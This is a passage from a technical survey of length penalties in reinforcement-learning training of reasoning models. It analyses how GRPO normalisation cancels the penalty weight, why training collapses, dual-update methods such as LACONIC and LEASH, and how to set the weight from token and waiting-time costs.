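| Right, 4,000 tokens | +1.00 | +0.89 | +0.45 | −0.45 |

At the smallest weight, length hardly counts. Above one third, the short wrong answer gets a higher advantage than the long right one.

A group of all right answers has no effect on training at λ = 0, but at any positive λ it pushes the model towards shorter responses at full strength. Lowering λ therefore does not gradually turn the penalty off. The push falls mainly on questions the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If each answer is right with probability 0.99, all the answers in a group of 16 are right 85% of the time. This falls to 19% at a probability of 0.9 and 0.3% at 0.7.

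This also changes how the Adaptive Length Penalty works, because Xiang and colleagues trained with GRPO. The solve rate is the same for every response in a group, so it cancels along with β when all the answers are right or all are wrong. The lower penalty for unsolved questions then has no effect. Their β was 10⁻⁷, which appears to be per token, so a 4,000-token response would lose at most 0.0004. A penalty that small could hardly have shortened MATH-500 responses by 72% if its effect depended on its size. The model probably learned to be brief on easy questions because they produced more groups with only right answers.

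### Evidence of the cancellation

Arora and Zanette noticed the problem in their own reward. If all the answers to a question are right and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, dividing by the standard deviation makes the highest advantage √3, or about 1.73, for every α. When they normalised the advantages this way, both length and accuracy fell sharply. Their main experiments therefore subtract the average reward of the other responses but skip the division. With this method, the four right answers in the example get advantages of +0.10, +0.03, −0.03 and −0.10 at λ = 0.05, and doubling λ doubles each advantage.

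Li and colleagues later tested the same reward with GRPO's standard advantages on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It scored 76.0% on MATH-500 with 1,349 tokens per response at α = 0.01, and 60.5% with 1,265 tokens at α = 0.2. Making α twenty times as large shortened responses by only 6%, as we would expect if α cancels in most groups, though accuracy still differed. Training with GRPO and no penalty gave 87.2% and 5,788 tokens. Li and colleagues blame the reward's division by the spread of lengths, which makes the penalty per token very large once responses to easy questions become similar in length. That may contribute, but GRPO divides by the same spread whenever all the answers are right. The test is also unfair to Arora and Zanette, who had warned against GRPO's normalisation.

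A linear penalty does similar damage. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with GRPO and a linear length penalty. On GSM8K, the average response fell from 1,700 tokens to 224, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by only one point. Accuracy fell most on the easiest questions, which is consistent with the pressure to shorten responses coming mainly from groups of sampled answers that are all correct.

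In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the cancellation of β for a penalty on only the tokens after the model first reaches an answer. In a sample from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the first complete answer matched the final one 96% of the time. About 40% of the reasoning came after that point, whether the answer was right or wrong. Their reward for a right answer is 1 minus β times the number of tokens after the answer first appears. They train only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers, a filter taken from DAPO that removes the groups in which β cancels.

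Without the filter, the penalty weight β still had some effect. Under GRPO, β = 0.0002 gave about 4% higher accuracy than 0.0005 and a length reduction about 4% smaller, presumably because many groups contained both correct and incorrect responses. DAPO reached the same accuracy as GRPO in 50 steps instead of 250. However, DAPO also penalises responses near the length limit, and Chang and colleagues credit that penalty for the speed, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

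Their final 1.5-billion-parameter model used 53% fewer tokens and raised average accuracy on five test sets from 44.7% to 52.0%. Much of that gain may come from the 8,192-token cutoff used in testing. Under this cutoff, the original model scored 19.2% on AIME 2024 and the trained model scored 29.0%. Another team measured the original model at 29.8% with a 32,000-token limit.

### Does charging wrong answers cause collapse?

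Length collapse is a sudden fall in both response length and accuracy during training. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute it mainly to length penalties on wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps, using groups of 16. In one set of runs, right answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short, and a separate term with weight β applied to wrong answers. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, where the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens before training.

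| Reward | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| β = 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

These runs do not support the explanation, because the formula has the wrong sign. As printed, a wrong answer loses β(1 − ℓ/L), where L is the maximum length, so short wrong answers lose more than long ones, which should encourage longer wrong answers. At step 600, the runs with larger β had longer responses and higher accuracy, which fits the printed formula, though each setting had only one run.

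A different reward in the same study subtracts 0.3ℓ/L from every response, so it does penalise long wrong answers more than short ones. Accuracy under this reward fell to 68.0%, with 561 tokens. But training also collapsed under a reward that gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and in one of the two runs with β = 0. Collapse therefore doesn't require penalising wrong answers, and the evidence that doing so makes collapse more likely comes mostly from one configuration.

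The theoretical argument has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues say that normalised advantages grow without limit when all the answers are wrong and their lengths become similar. But in a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the lengths are identical, and in a group of 16, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9. The advantage per token of difference does grow without limit, so GRPO gives as much weight to differences of a few tokens as to differences of thousands.

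There is still a good reason not to penalize the length of wrong answers. Suppose the pressure to be brief makes the model start failing a question. If only right answers are penalized, its groups of sampled answers become a mix of right and wrong, and correctness then affects training more than length does. If nearly all the answers become wrong, the pressure to be brief stops. But if wrong answers are penalized too, groups with only wrong answers train the model to be even briefer, which makes it less likely to recover.

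Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, rewards brevity only in right answers, measures length against a running average and adjusts the bonus during training. In one run, the trained model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the original model. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in the set fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. When every answer in a group is right, a smaller bonus doesn't reduce the pressure to shorten answers, because GRPO cancels the bonus's weight there too.

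### A baseline shifted by wrong answers

Peng and colleagues identify a separate problem in mixed groups. If a right answer earns 1 − γℓ and a wrong one earns 0, the wrong answers lower the group's average reward without adding any length penalty of their own. Let q be the share of right answers in the group and M their mean length. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a right answer is

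(1 − q) − γ(ℓ − qM).

The response's length is therefore compared with qM instead of M. Suppose two of four answers are right, with lengths of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and γ = 0.05 per thousand tokens. The two right answers have advantages of 0.475 and 0.375. If the length comparison used only the right answers, these advantages would be 0.55 and 0.45.

Both numbers fall by 0.075, so the short answer's lead over the long one stays the same. The shift weakens the reward for being right, especially on hard questions with long answers. GRPO's normalisation largely removes this effect because the standard deviation shrinks as well. In this example, the two right answers get normalised advantages of 1.11 and 0.88, which average almost the 1.00 that each would get without a length penalty. The shift therefore matters mainly for methods that don't divide by the standard deviation.

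The proposed remedy, DDCA, computes one advantage for correctness and another for length. It compares the length of each correct answer only with that of the other correct answers, and gives wrong answers no length advantage. DDCA then multiplies the length advantage by the share of correct answers, so the length penalty is weaker on hard questions. Neither step divides by the group's standard deviation of rewards, so the penalty weight keeps its effect.

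Removing each part in turn gave these results for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0%, 4,662 tokens | 21.9%, 12,158 tokens |
| DDCA | 86.2%, 3,248 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |
| Without scaling by the share of right answers | 86.3%, 3,044 tokens | 21.9%, 8,992 tokens |
| Without the separate comparison | 86.5%, 3,973 tokens | 25.4%, 11,111 tokens |

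Scaling by the share of right answers seems to account for most of the accuracy gain on AIME, although 4.6 points amounts to fewer than two of the test's thirty problems. Comparing right answers only with each other mainly saved tokens. This is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' theory that the shifted baseline penalises length too heavily, because correcting the baseline made responses shorter.

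### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting

Li and colleagues' method, group-relative reward rescaling or GR³, divides the reward by a factor that grows with length:

rescaled reward = R / (1 + αℓ/m).

R is the original reward, m is the average length of the group's responses and α is the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.33, a right answer gets a reward of 0.86 at half the average length, 0.75 at the average and 0.60 at twice the average. A wrong answer gets zero at any length. For a right answer of average length, each extra token lowers the reward by about 0.19/m, which is ten times as much when responses average 1,000 tokens as when they average 10,000.

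With right-or-wrong rewards, multiplying the reward by a length factor is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from right answers only. With rewards on a continuous scale, such as scores for chat responses, multiplying makes a better response lose more for the same extra length. GRPO without a length penalty raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its responses from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. GR³, which multiplies, reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens.

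Li and colleagues choose α by running a short trial and taking the largest value at which a correct answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. This fails when every answer in a group is correct, because the group's average rescaled reward is then higher than the reward for an answer of average length. They therefore drop these groups, which also removes the groups in which α would nearly cancel out. In their experiments, this filter may explain much of GR³'s lead over Arora and Zanette's reward.

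On mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave these results.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 39.4%, 14,032 tokens | 92.1%, 3,994 tokens |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 44.7%, 12,540 tokens | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens |
| GR³ | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens | 46.9%, 8,582 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |

On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GR³ saved about 3,500 tokens per response compared with GRPO but scored slightly lower, 41.6 against 42.4.

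### Truncation with batch-wise normalisation

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training algorithm matters more than the shape of the penalty. It uses the simplest penalty, a zero reward for any response over 4,000 tokens, and makes three changes to GRPO.

The first is to subtract each group's mean reward as before but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 questions. Liu and colleagues made this change because truncation adds noise to the rewards within a group. The change would also restore the effect of λ in a per-token penalty. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.4, the shortest of the four right answers in the earlier example gets an advantage of 0.19 at λ = 0.05 and 0.004 at λ = 0.001. In their experiment on AIME 2024, batch-wise normalisation was about three points more accurate than GRPO with roughly the same number of tokens.

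The second change loosens GRPO's limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The usual limit often blocked updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start new lines of reasoning.

The third drops questions on which all 16 responses earn zero or all earn one, and samples others until the batch is full. Early in training, nearly half of the questions had only zero rewards, often because every response was too long. Without this filter, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the 4,000-token limit. With it, they shortened quickly and then lengthened to use more of the limit. The filter probably helps by filling the batch with questions that affect training, since groups with equal rewards have zero advantages under a truncation reward. Liu and colleagues instead say that the model overfits to easy questions without the filter.

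| Model | Before DLER, five test sets | After DLER |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.7%, 10,499 tokens | 56.7%, 2,466 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.0%, 7,747 tokens | 69.7%, 2,405 tokens |

Other teams' tests of the DLER-trained 7-billion-parameter model gave conflicting results on hard problems. Li and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and measured 49.5% accuracy on AIME 2024, below the original model's 52.4%. Chang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and measured 51.3%, above the original model's 37.7%. DLER's advantage is therefore clearest when the user also limits length. A stronger model, Nemotron-8B, fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME 2024 after DLER training. Applying only the largest quarter of the parameter changes to the original model, scaled to 70% of their size, restored its accuracy and still halved the length of its responses on that test.

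Liu and colleagues also used their training recipe with other penalties, including the maximum-length reward from L1. The results fell on roughly the same curve of accuracy against length, so changing the penalty mostly traded one for the other. Truncation took the least compute to train with, because generation stops at the limit.

### Where does accuracy peak?

The best length depends on the questions and on how the model was trained. In Li and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, the most accurate 7-billion-parameter model, trained with GR³, averaged 7,923 tokens. Models that averaged 3,272 and 13,213 tokens scored eight to eleven points lower. These models were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

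Varying the penalty strength within a single method is more informative. With GR³ on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, α = 1 gave short responses and small accuracy gains. Reducing α to 0.33 improved accuracy, but reducing it further to 0.2 or 0.1 mostly made responses longer. Peng and colleagues found that the best penalty depends on how difficult the problems are. Raising DDCA's penalty weight from 0.2 to 0.3 improved accuracy on MATH-500, but on the harder AIME 2025 each increase lowered accuracy, from 24.9% at 0.2 to 23.1% at 0.5.

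Responses that are too short omit steps the model needs. Li and colleagues give an example from a model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward under GRPO. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees anticlockwise, the model wrote a single line of incorrect trigonometry and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

One reason overly long responses lose accuracy is that they run out of tokens. Chang and colleagues examined responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that were still reasoning at the 8,192-token limit. On average across four test sets, 23% of these responses already contained the right answer, and about 60% of their reasoning came after it. A higher limit would let some of these responses finish, so the length at which accuracy peaks also depends on the test's token limit.

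## Can training adjust the penalty to meet a budget?

If the weight λ on the length penalty is fixed, a developer may need several training runs to find a value that meets a budget. A dual update instead adjusts λ during training, raising it while the average response length is over the budget and lowering it while the average is under. The budget applies to the average over the training questions.

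### The dual update

By weak duality, every λ gives an upper bound G(λ) on the accuracy of any policy within the budget B. The aim is to find the λ with the lowest bound. Suppose π is the best policy at the current λ. At another value λ′, the Lagrangian of π is G(λ) + (λ′ − λ)(B − C(π)), and the best policy at λ′ does at least as well, so

G(λ′) ≥ G(λ) + (λ′ − λ)(B − C(π)).

If π overspends, B − C(π) is negative, and any smaller λ′ gives a bound at least as high as the current one. Only a larger λ can lower the bound. If π underspends, only a smaller λ can. Training therefore alternates between two steps:

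1. Improve the model by reinforcement learning, with the length penalty at the current λ.
2. Replace λ with max{0, λ + η(L̄/B − 1)}, where L̄ is the average length in the latest batch and η is the step size.

Because the formula divides length by the budget, λ is now the penalty for B extra tokens. In theory the first step finds the best model for the current λ, but in practice it is a single training step. Here are three updates with a budget of 2,000 tokens, η = 0.02 and a starting λ of 0.100.

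| Update | Average length | L̄/B − 1 | New λ | Penalty per extra thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | +0.5 | 0.110 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 2,400 | +0.2 | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 1,800 | −0.1 | 0.112 | 0.056 |

At the second update, λ rises even though responses are already getting shorter, because their average length is still over the budget. At the third, the average is under the budget, but λ has barely fallen. Because of this lag, lengths can keep falling after the average drops below the budget.

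When a budget has no matching λ, the updates switch back and forth between two policies. For example, with a budget of 8,000 tokens for questions A, B and C, the system uses either 7,000 tokens or 11,000. The dual update raises λ three times as much after the system uses 11,000 tokens as it lowers λ after the system uses 7,000. The system therefore uses 7,000 tokens three quarters of the time, and its average is 8,000. Choosing between the two policies with a biased coin would produce the same mixture, but a developer who keeps only the last model gets one allocation or the other.

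### A cost that stops at the budget

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, train models with dual updates. Both change the penalty in the first step. The exact Lagrangian subtracts λ(L/B − 1) from the reward for a response of L tokens. For a response under the budget, this is a bonus. With λ = 0.1 and a budget of 2,000, a wrong answer of 100 tokens earns 0.095. Both methods instead subtract

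λ × max{0, L/B − 1},

which is zero for any response within the budget. They still update λ from the plain average length.

LACONIC tested the linear cost on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with a budget of 550 tokens. During training, accuracy fell from 40% to 8% and the average response fell below 10 tokens. The model later recovered, probably because such short responses drove λ down until training rewarded only correctness. It finished at 37.2% accuracy with 576 tokens, compared with 37.2% and 566 tokens under the one-sided cost. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, with a budget of 1,500 tokens, the linear cost also caused an early collapse, and the final model was less accurate and gave longer responses than under the one-sided cost (47.4% with 3,281 tokens, against 48.3% with 2,119).

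GRPO's normalisation probably contributed to the collapse, because it cancels λ in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong. The one-sided cost removes the pressure to be brief in these groups once every response fits the budget. Li, Ma and colleagues chose the one-sided cost to avoid such a collapse, but they don't report testing the linear cost.

LEASH also limits the final reward to between −1 and 1. A wrong answer already earns −1, so the length penalty cannot lower its reward further. LEASH therefore penalises excess length only in correct answers, whereas LACONIC penalises it in wrong answers too.

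### Why the one-sided cost relaxes a different budget

Two responses of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens meet an average budget of 2,000. Their penalties cancel under the linear cost, but under the one-sided cost the long response loses 0.5λ and the short one gains nothing, so a model whose average length is exactly on budget is still penalized. The one-sided cost is the Lagrangian relaxation of a limit on average excess, not on average length.

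This can waste tokens. In the earlier example with an average budget of 4,000 tokens, easy questions need 1,000 tokens and hard ones need 7,000, and the best policy is right 77.5% of the time. Under the one-sided cost, using 4,000 tokens on an easy question carries no more penalty than using 1,000. If the model uses 4,000 tokens on each easy question and 7,000 on each hard one, the average is 5,500 and λ rises. Going 3,000 tokens over the budget on a hard question raises accuracy by 0.40 but adds a penalty of 0.75λ, so the model stops doing it once λ exceeds about 0.53. If every response then uses 4,000 tokens, the average equals the budget and λ stops changing. Accuracy is 57.5%, the same as with a cap of 4,000 tokens on each answer.

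### LACONIC's ceiling and its guarantee

LACONIC sets a ceiling on λ so that a long right answer never earns less than a short wrong one. A wrong answer within the budget earns 0. If training cuts responses off at Lmax tokens, the longest right answer earns 1 − λ(Lmax − B)/B, which is at least 0 as long as

λ ≤ B/(Lmax − B).

With B = 2,000 and Lmax = 4,000, the ceiling is 1. At that value, a correct 3,000-token answer gets a reward of 0.5, and a correct 4,000-token answer gets 0.

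The ceiling also limits how much accuracy the one-sided cost can lose. Let E(π) be the average of max{0, L/B − 1} under policy π, π* the best policy within the average budget, and π₁ the policy that training converges to. Since π₁ maximises A − λE at the final λ,

A(π*) − A(π₁) ≤ λE(π*) − λE(π₁) ≤ λE(π*).

In the example with easy and hard questions, E(π*) is 0.375 and λ is about 0.53, so the bound is 0.20, which equals the actual loss. More generally, if a policy's average length is at most B and no response is longer than Lmax, its E is at most (Lmax − B)/Lmax. Multiplying this by the ceiling on λ gives a maximum loss of B/Lmax.

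At LACONIC's main setting, with B = 2,000 and Lmax = 4,000, the bound guarantees only that accuracy is within 50 percentage points of the best possible. Liu, Zhao and colleagues call the bound conservative and note that it tightens when Lmax is much larger than B. With Lmax = 32,000 it would be about 6 points, but the ceiling on the penalty would then be 0.033 per thousand tokens, which may be too low to enforce the budget.

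The proof assumes that the ceiling is high enough, that training finds the best policy at each λ, and that average length falls smoothly as λ rises. Questions with sharp thresholds break the smoothness assumption, as in the three-question example. Average length may not even fall steadily, because the one-sided cost only ensures that average excess never rises with λ. Lengths below the budget carry no penalty and can vary freely.

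### Results for LACONIC

Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B for 300 steps with a budget of 2,000 tokens. They cut off training responses at about 4,000 tokens and test responses at about 32,000. The scores below are averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 48.40% | 3,484 |
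| Arora and Zanette's fixed penalty | 47.19% | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71% | 2,819 |
| L1, exact length | 44.56% | 3,904 |
| L1, maximum length | 45.42% | 2,231 |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.28% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, budget of 1,000 | 47.05% | 1,643 |

LACONIC did slightly better than ThinkPrune, scoring 0.6 points higher with 357 fewer tokens. L1's maximum-length model used fewer tokens than LACONIC did with a budget of 2,000, but LACONIC with a budget of 1,000 used fewer tokens than L1 and was more accurate.

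The dual update accounts for only part of the reduction. GRPO without a penalty shortened responses by a third, presumably because of the 4,000-token cut-off in training. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) raises this problem for length penalties generally, since many experiments use a much shorter limit in training than the original model had. LACONIC used 29% fewer tokens than plain GRPO on DeepScaleR and 40% fewer on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where its budget was 1,500 tokens.

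A better test of the dual update is to hold λ fixed and change nothing else. With a budget of 1,000, fixed values gave these results:

| λ | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46.76% | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.58% | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.53% | 1,528 |
| Adjusted during training | 47.05% | 1,643 |

Adjusting λ during training gave 5.5 points higher accuracy than fixing it at 0.05, with responses of about the same length. The Lagrangian does not predict this gap, because the best policy at a given λ does not depend on how λ reached that value. The advantage must come from what happens during training. One likely reason is that λ falls once responses fit the budget, so the remaining steps mostly reward correctness.

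The step size η made little difference. With a budget of 1,500, values from 0.001 to 0.01 gave accuracies between 47.6% and 48.3% and lengths between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. Training was 19% faster than with plain GRPO and used 22% less GPU memory, because the responses were shorter.

The researchers also trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. LACONIC scored 52.2% with 1,096 tokens, while GRPO scored 55.0% with 2,042 and L1's maximum-length method scored 51.6% with 1,192. Even the GRPO model averaged under 3,000 tokens on AIME, so this experiment does not show how well dual updates control the much longer traces of current reasoning models.

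### Results for LEASH

LEASH allows responses of about 31,000 tokens during training, so a short cut-off can't explain its token savings. Li, Ma and colleagues compared an adjusted λ with one held at its starting value, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. They averaged the scores over four mathematics competitions.

| Model and target length | Before training | Constant λ | Adjusted λ |
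|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 | 33.1%, 15,727 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| 4B, 12,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
| 4B, 8,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

Adjusting λ helped in the first two rows and made almost no difference in the third. Each comparison used only one constant λ, 0.1 for the small model and 0.2 for the larger one, so a better constant might have done as well as the adjusted λ. On general science and knowledge questions, the 4B model with a target of 12,000 was slightly more accurate with a constant λ, at 71.2% against 70.4%. The paper's text mistakenly attributes the constant version's gain to the adjusted one.

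With the target of 4,000 tokens, λ rose until about step 150 and then fell close to zero by about step 450. Over the same period, the average training response fell from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000. By the end, nearly every training response was under 4,000 tokens. The one-sided cost acted more like a cap on each answer than a limit on the average.

### One length weight or one per group?

In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared LEASH's dual update with another way of setting the length weight. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct to answer questions about videos, with separate rewards for format, correctness and length. The length reward is 1 for responses of up to 1,596 tokens, then falls steadily to 0 at 4,096.

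The researchers' own method, GRAB, chooses new reward weights for each group of 16 responses to the same question. It standardises the rewards and finds the weights that make their weighted sum vary least within the group. The Lagrangian baseline uses one length weight for all questions and adjusts it after each step. The researchers tuned its target to 2,500 tokens so that its responses would be about as long as GRAB's in testing. A third model had fixed weights of 1 for format, 2 for correctness and 1 for length.

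| Test | Fixed weights | Lagrangian | GRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-TimeLens | 42.9%, 931 tokens | 40.2%, 556 tokens | 43.4%, 579 tokens |
| ActivityNet-Captions | 44.0%, 2,013 tokens | 42.2%, 1,212 tokens | 44.2%, 1,231 tokens |
| VideoMME | 68.0%, 4,310 tokens | 65.7%, 3,806 tokens | 67.7%, 3,736 tokens |

In the first two tests, the model must find when an event happens, and the score is the share of predicted time spans that match the true span closely enough. The third test uses multiple-choice questions. Averaged over three runs, GRAB scored 0.8 to 3.2 points higher than the Lagrangian baseline on all nine measures in the main comparison. On Charades-TimeLens, GRAB's score varied by about 0.3 points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain its lead there.

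The best policy for an average budget needs only one length weight for all questions. Li, Guo and colleagues argue that a single weight falls short because the right trade-off between accuracy and length differs between questions, but that can't be true of this policy. GRAB may instead help by giving a clearer training signal, since it also changes the weight on format for each group.

The same paper has some evidence that adjusting λ works better than fixing it. On Charades-TimeLens, raising the fixed length weight from 1 to 4 cut responses from 931 to 468 tokens and accuracy from 42.9% to 37.8%. The Lagrangian baseline reached 40.2% at 556 tokens, while a straight line between the two fixed-weight results gives about 38.8% at that length. However, no fixed-weight run had that length, so its accuracy there may be higher than this estimate.

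### Why a budget met in training can fail in use

Test lengths exceeded the training target in every LACONIC and LEASH average above. They also varied widely between test sets.

| Trained model | Target | Shortest test-set average | Longest test-set average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACONIC, DeepScaleR-1.5B, mathematics only | 2,000 | 1,556 (MATH) | 3,976 (AIME 2024) |
| LEASH, 1.5B | 4,000 | 2,222 (MMLU-Pro) | 6,779 (AIME 2024) |
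| LEASH, 4B | 8,000 | 3,406 (MMLU-Pro) | 14,671 (HMMT 2025) |
| Lagrangian baseline, video | 2,500 | 556 (Charades-TimeLens) | 4,489 (MLVU) |

The dual update controls the average length over the training questions, so the average changes if the mix of questions changes. The LACONIC model would average 2,000 tokens on a mix of 18% AIME problems and 82% MATH problems, but 2,766 on an even mix. λ can't be adjusted to correct this after training because it is only used during training.

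A short cut-off in training widens the difference. LACONIC counts a response that would have run to 10,000 tokens as about 4,000 because it is cut off, so λ stays lower than it would if the response could finish. LEASH missed its targets on the competition problems even though its cut-off is almost the same in training and testing, so a change in the questions is enough to make a model miss its budget.

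An operator who expects a new mix of questions can continue the dual updates on a sample of them.

### Training for several budgets

Another option is to train one model on many budgets. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* proposes this and compares eleven training objectives on 4- and 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agents that have a budget for tokens, tool calls or turns.

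Two of the rewards use a separate learned λ for each budget. "Rate" raises λ for a budget when the agent exceeds that budget too often. It caps λ at 1, which serves the same purpose as LACONIC's ceiling and keeps a success over budget from scoring below a failure within budget. "Dual" combines a learned penalty for exceeding the budget with a linear penalty for the size of the excess, each capped at 0.5. The training algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation of rewards, so the learned penalties keep their effect.

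Dual, which learns the penalty, had the smallest average gap to the best method at each budget. But a fixed penalty that rises along an S-shaped curve beyond the budget most often had the highest success rate within a given budget, and a fixed reward of −1 for any overspending generally produced the best compliance. The gains from training with overspending penalties carried over to budgets not used in training and, for limits on turns, to a new benchmark. Each setting had only one training seed, so small differences between the rewards may be due to chance.

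### Holding accuracy steady instead of length

A developer can also reverse the problem and ask for the shortest responses that keep accuracy above a reference level. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, do this with an adaptive penalty called A-DLP. The reward is the plain one, correctness minus λ times length. After each batch, λ becomes

max{0, λ + η(accuracy − reference)}.

The penalty therefore grows when the model is more accurate than the reference and shrinks when it is less accurate. In the Lagrangian of the reversed problem, the multiplier weights accuracy and corresponds to 1/λ. A-DLP therefore moves λ in the same direction as a dual update would, but by a different amount.

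Su and Cardie trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with a reference accuracy of 0.62, the model's accuracy on the first training batch. The starting λ and η were both 0.001. Responses became more than 50% shorter, and accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. With a fixed λ, accuracy and length both collapsed after about 100 steps. A-DLP's λ reached zero at about that point and stayed near zero, and training responses settled at 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, down from about 5,000.

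The starting penalty was very high. If length is in tokens, as in the formula, a λ of 0.001 means that the penalty for a thousand tokens cancels the reward for a right answer. A right answer of 3,000 tokens then scores −2, less than a wrong answer of 1,500 tokens, which scores −1.5. That explains both the fast shortening and the collapse when λ was fixed. A-DLP seems to have avoided the collapse mainly by lowering the penalty early enough, since λ was already near zero when lengths settled.

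It also depended on its settings:

- With a reference of 0.7, λ reached zero within ten steps, and responses stayed long.
- With a reference of 0.5, λ kept rising until about step 120, then fell too slowly to prevent a collapse.
- With η = 0.0001, λ again fell too slowly, and the model collapsed.
- With η = 0.01, λ swung sharply between batches, but training survived.

Su and Cardie recommend setting the step size η equal to the starting λ, so that λ can fall to zero in about ten steps after accuracy drops by 0.1. Each batch had only 64 questions, so its measured accuracy could easily be off by several points. Choosing a reference accuracy also gives the developer no direct control over token use.

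### Penalties that follow a schedule

Other methods change the penalty during training without aiming at a budget. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, first reward long reasoning and later penalise it. Their method, BINGO, uses a scoring function to separate tokens that matter to the answer from those that add little. It discourages the unimportant tokens throughout training. For important tokens in wrong answers, it fits a straight line to recent training accuracy and checks its slope. While accuracy is still rising fast enough, longer reasoning earns more. Once the slope falls below a threshold, the reward term becomes

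−α × t × (important tokens / important tokens in a reference response),

where α sets how fast the penalty grows and t counts the steps since the change. Unlike a dual update, this penalty keeps growing with t even if responses are already short.

*SmartThinker* (2026) sets a new length weight for each group of answers so that no right answer gets a negative advantage. The largest allowed weight is the share of wrong answers divided by the gap between the average and lowest length rewards. Suppose a group has three right answers with length rewards of 0, −0.2 and −0.6, and one wrong answer with a length reward of 0. The average is −0.2, so the largest allowed weight is 0.25/0.4, or 0.625, which gives the longest right answer an advantage of zero. If all the answers are right, the largest allowed weight is zero.

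At larger scale, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports training a 35-billion-parameter model with less weight on long correct answers. This change made responses substantially shorter, and the reward during training stayed similar. The method has no target length and no dual update. The largest model trained with a dual update in any of these experiments has 9 billion parameters.

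## How should the weight on efficiency be chosen?

A dual update finds a λ that meets a budget, but someone still has to choose the budget. It is often easier to set λ directly, from the price of tokens and the value of a correct answer:

λ = cost of a thousand tokens / value of a correct answer.

If a correct answer is worth $0.50 and a million tokens cost $10, a thousand tokens cost $0.01, or 2% of the value of a correct answer. So λ is 0.02 per thousand tokens, and reasoning should continue while another thousand tokens adds more than two percentage points of accuracy. The table applies this rule to questions A, B and C from the earlier example, at the same token price.

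| Value of a correct answer | λ per thousand tokens | Thousands of tokens for A, B and C | Token cost | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.06 | 0.167 | 1, 2, 1 | $0.04 | 1.55 |
| $0.20 | 0.05 | 1, 4, 1 | $0.06 | 1.75 |
| $0.50 | 0.02 | 2, 8, 1 | $0.11 | 1.89 |
| $5.00 | 0.002 | 4, 8, 8 | $0.20 | 1.95 |

A rough estimate is often enough. Any value between $0.40 and $1.00 leads to the same allocation as $0.50.

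A user's waiting time can cost more than the tokens. At 50 tokens per second, generating 1,000 tokens takes 20 seconds. If the user sits idle and their time is worth $30 an hour, that wait costs about $0.17. Including this cost raises λ from 0.02 to 0.35, which reduces the budget to 1,000 tokens per question.

### When errors are costly

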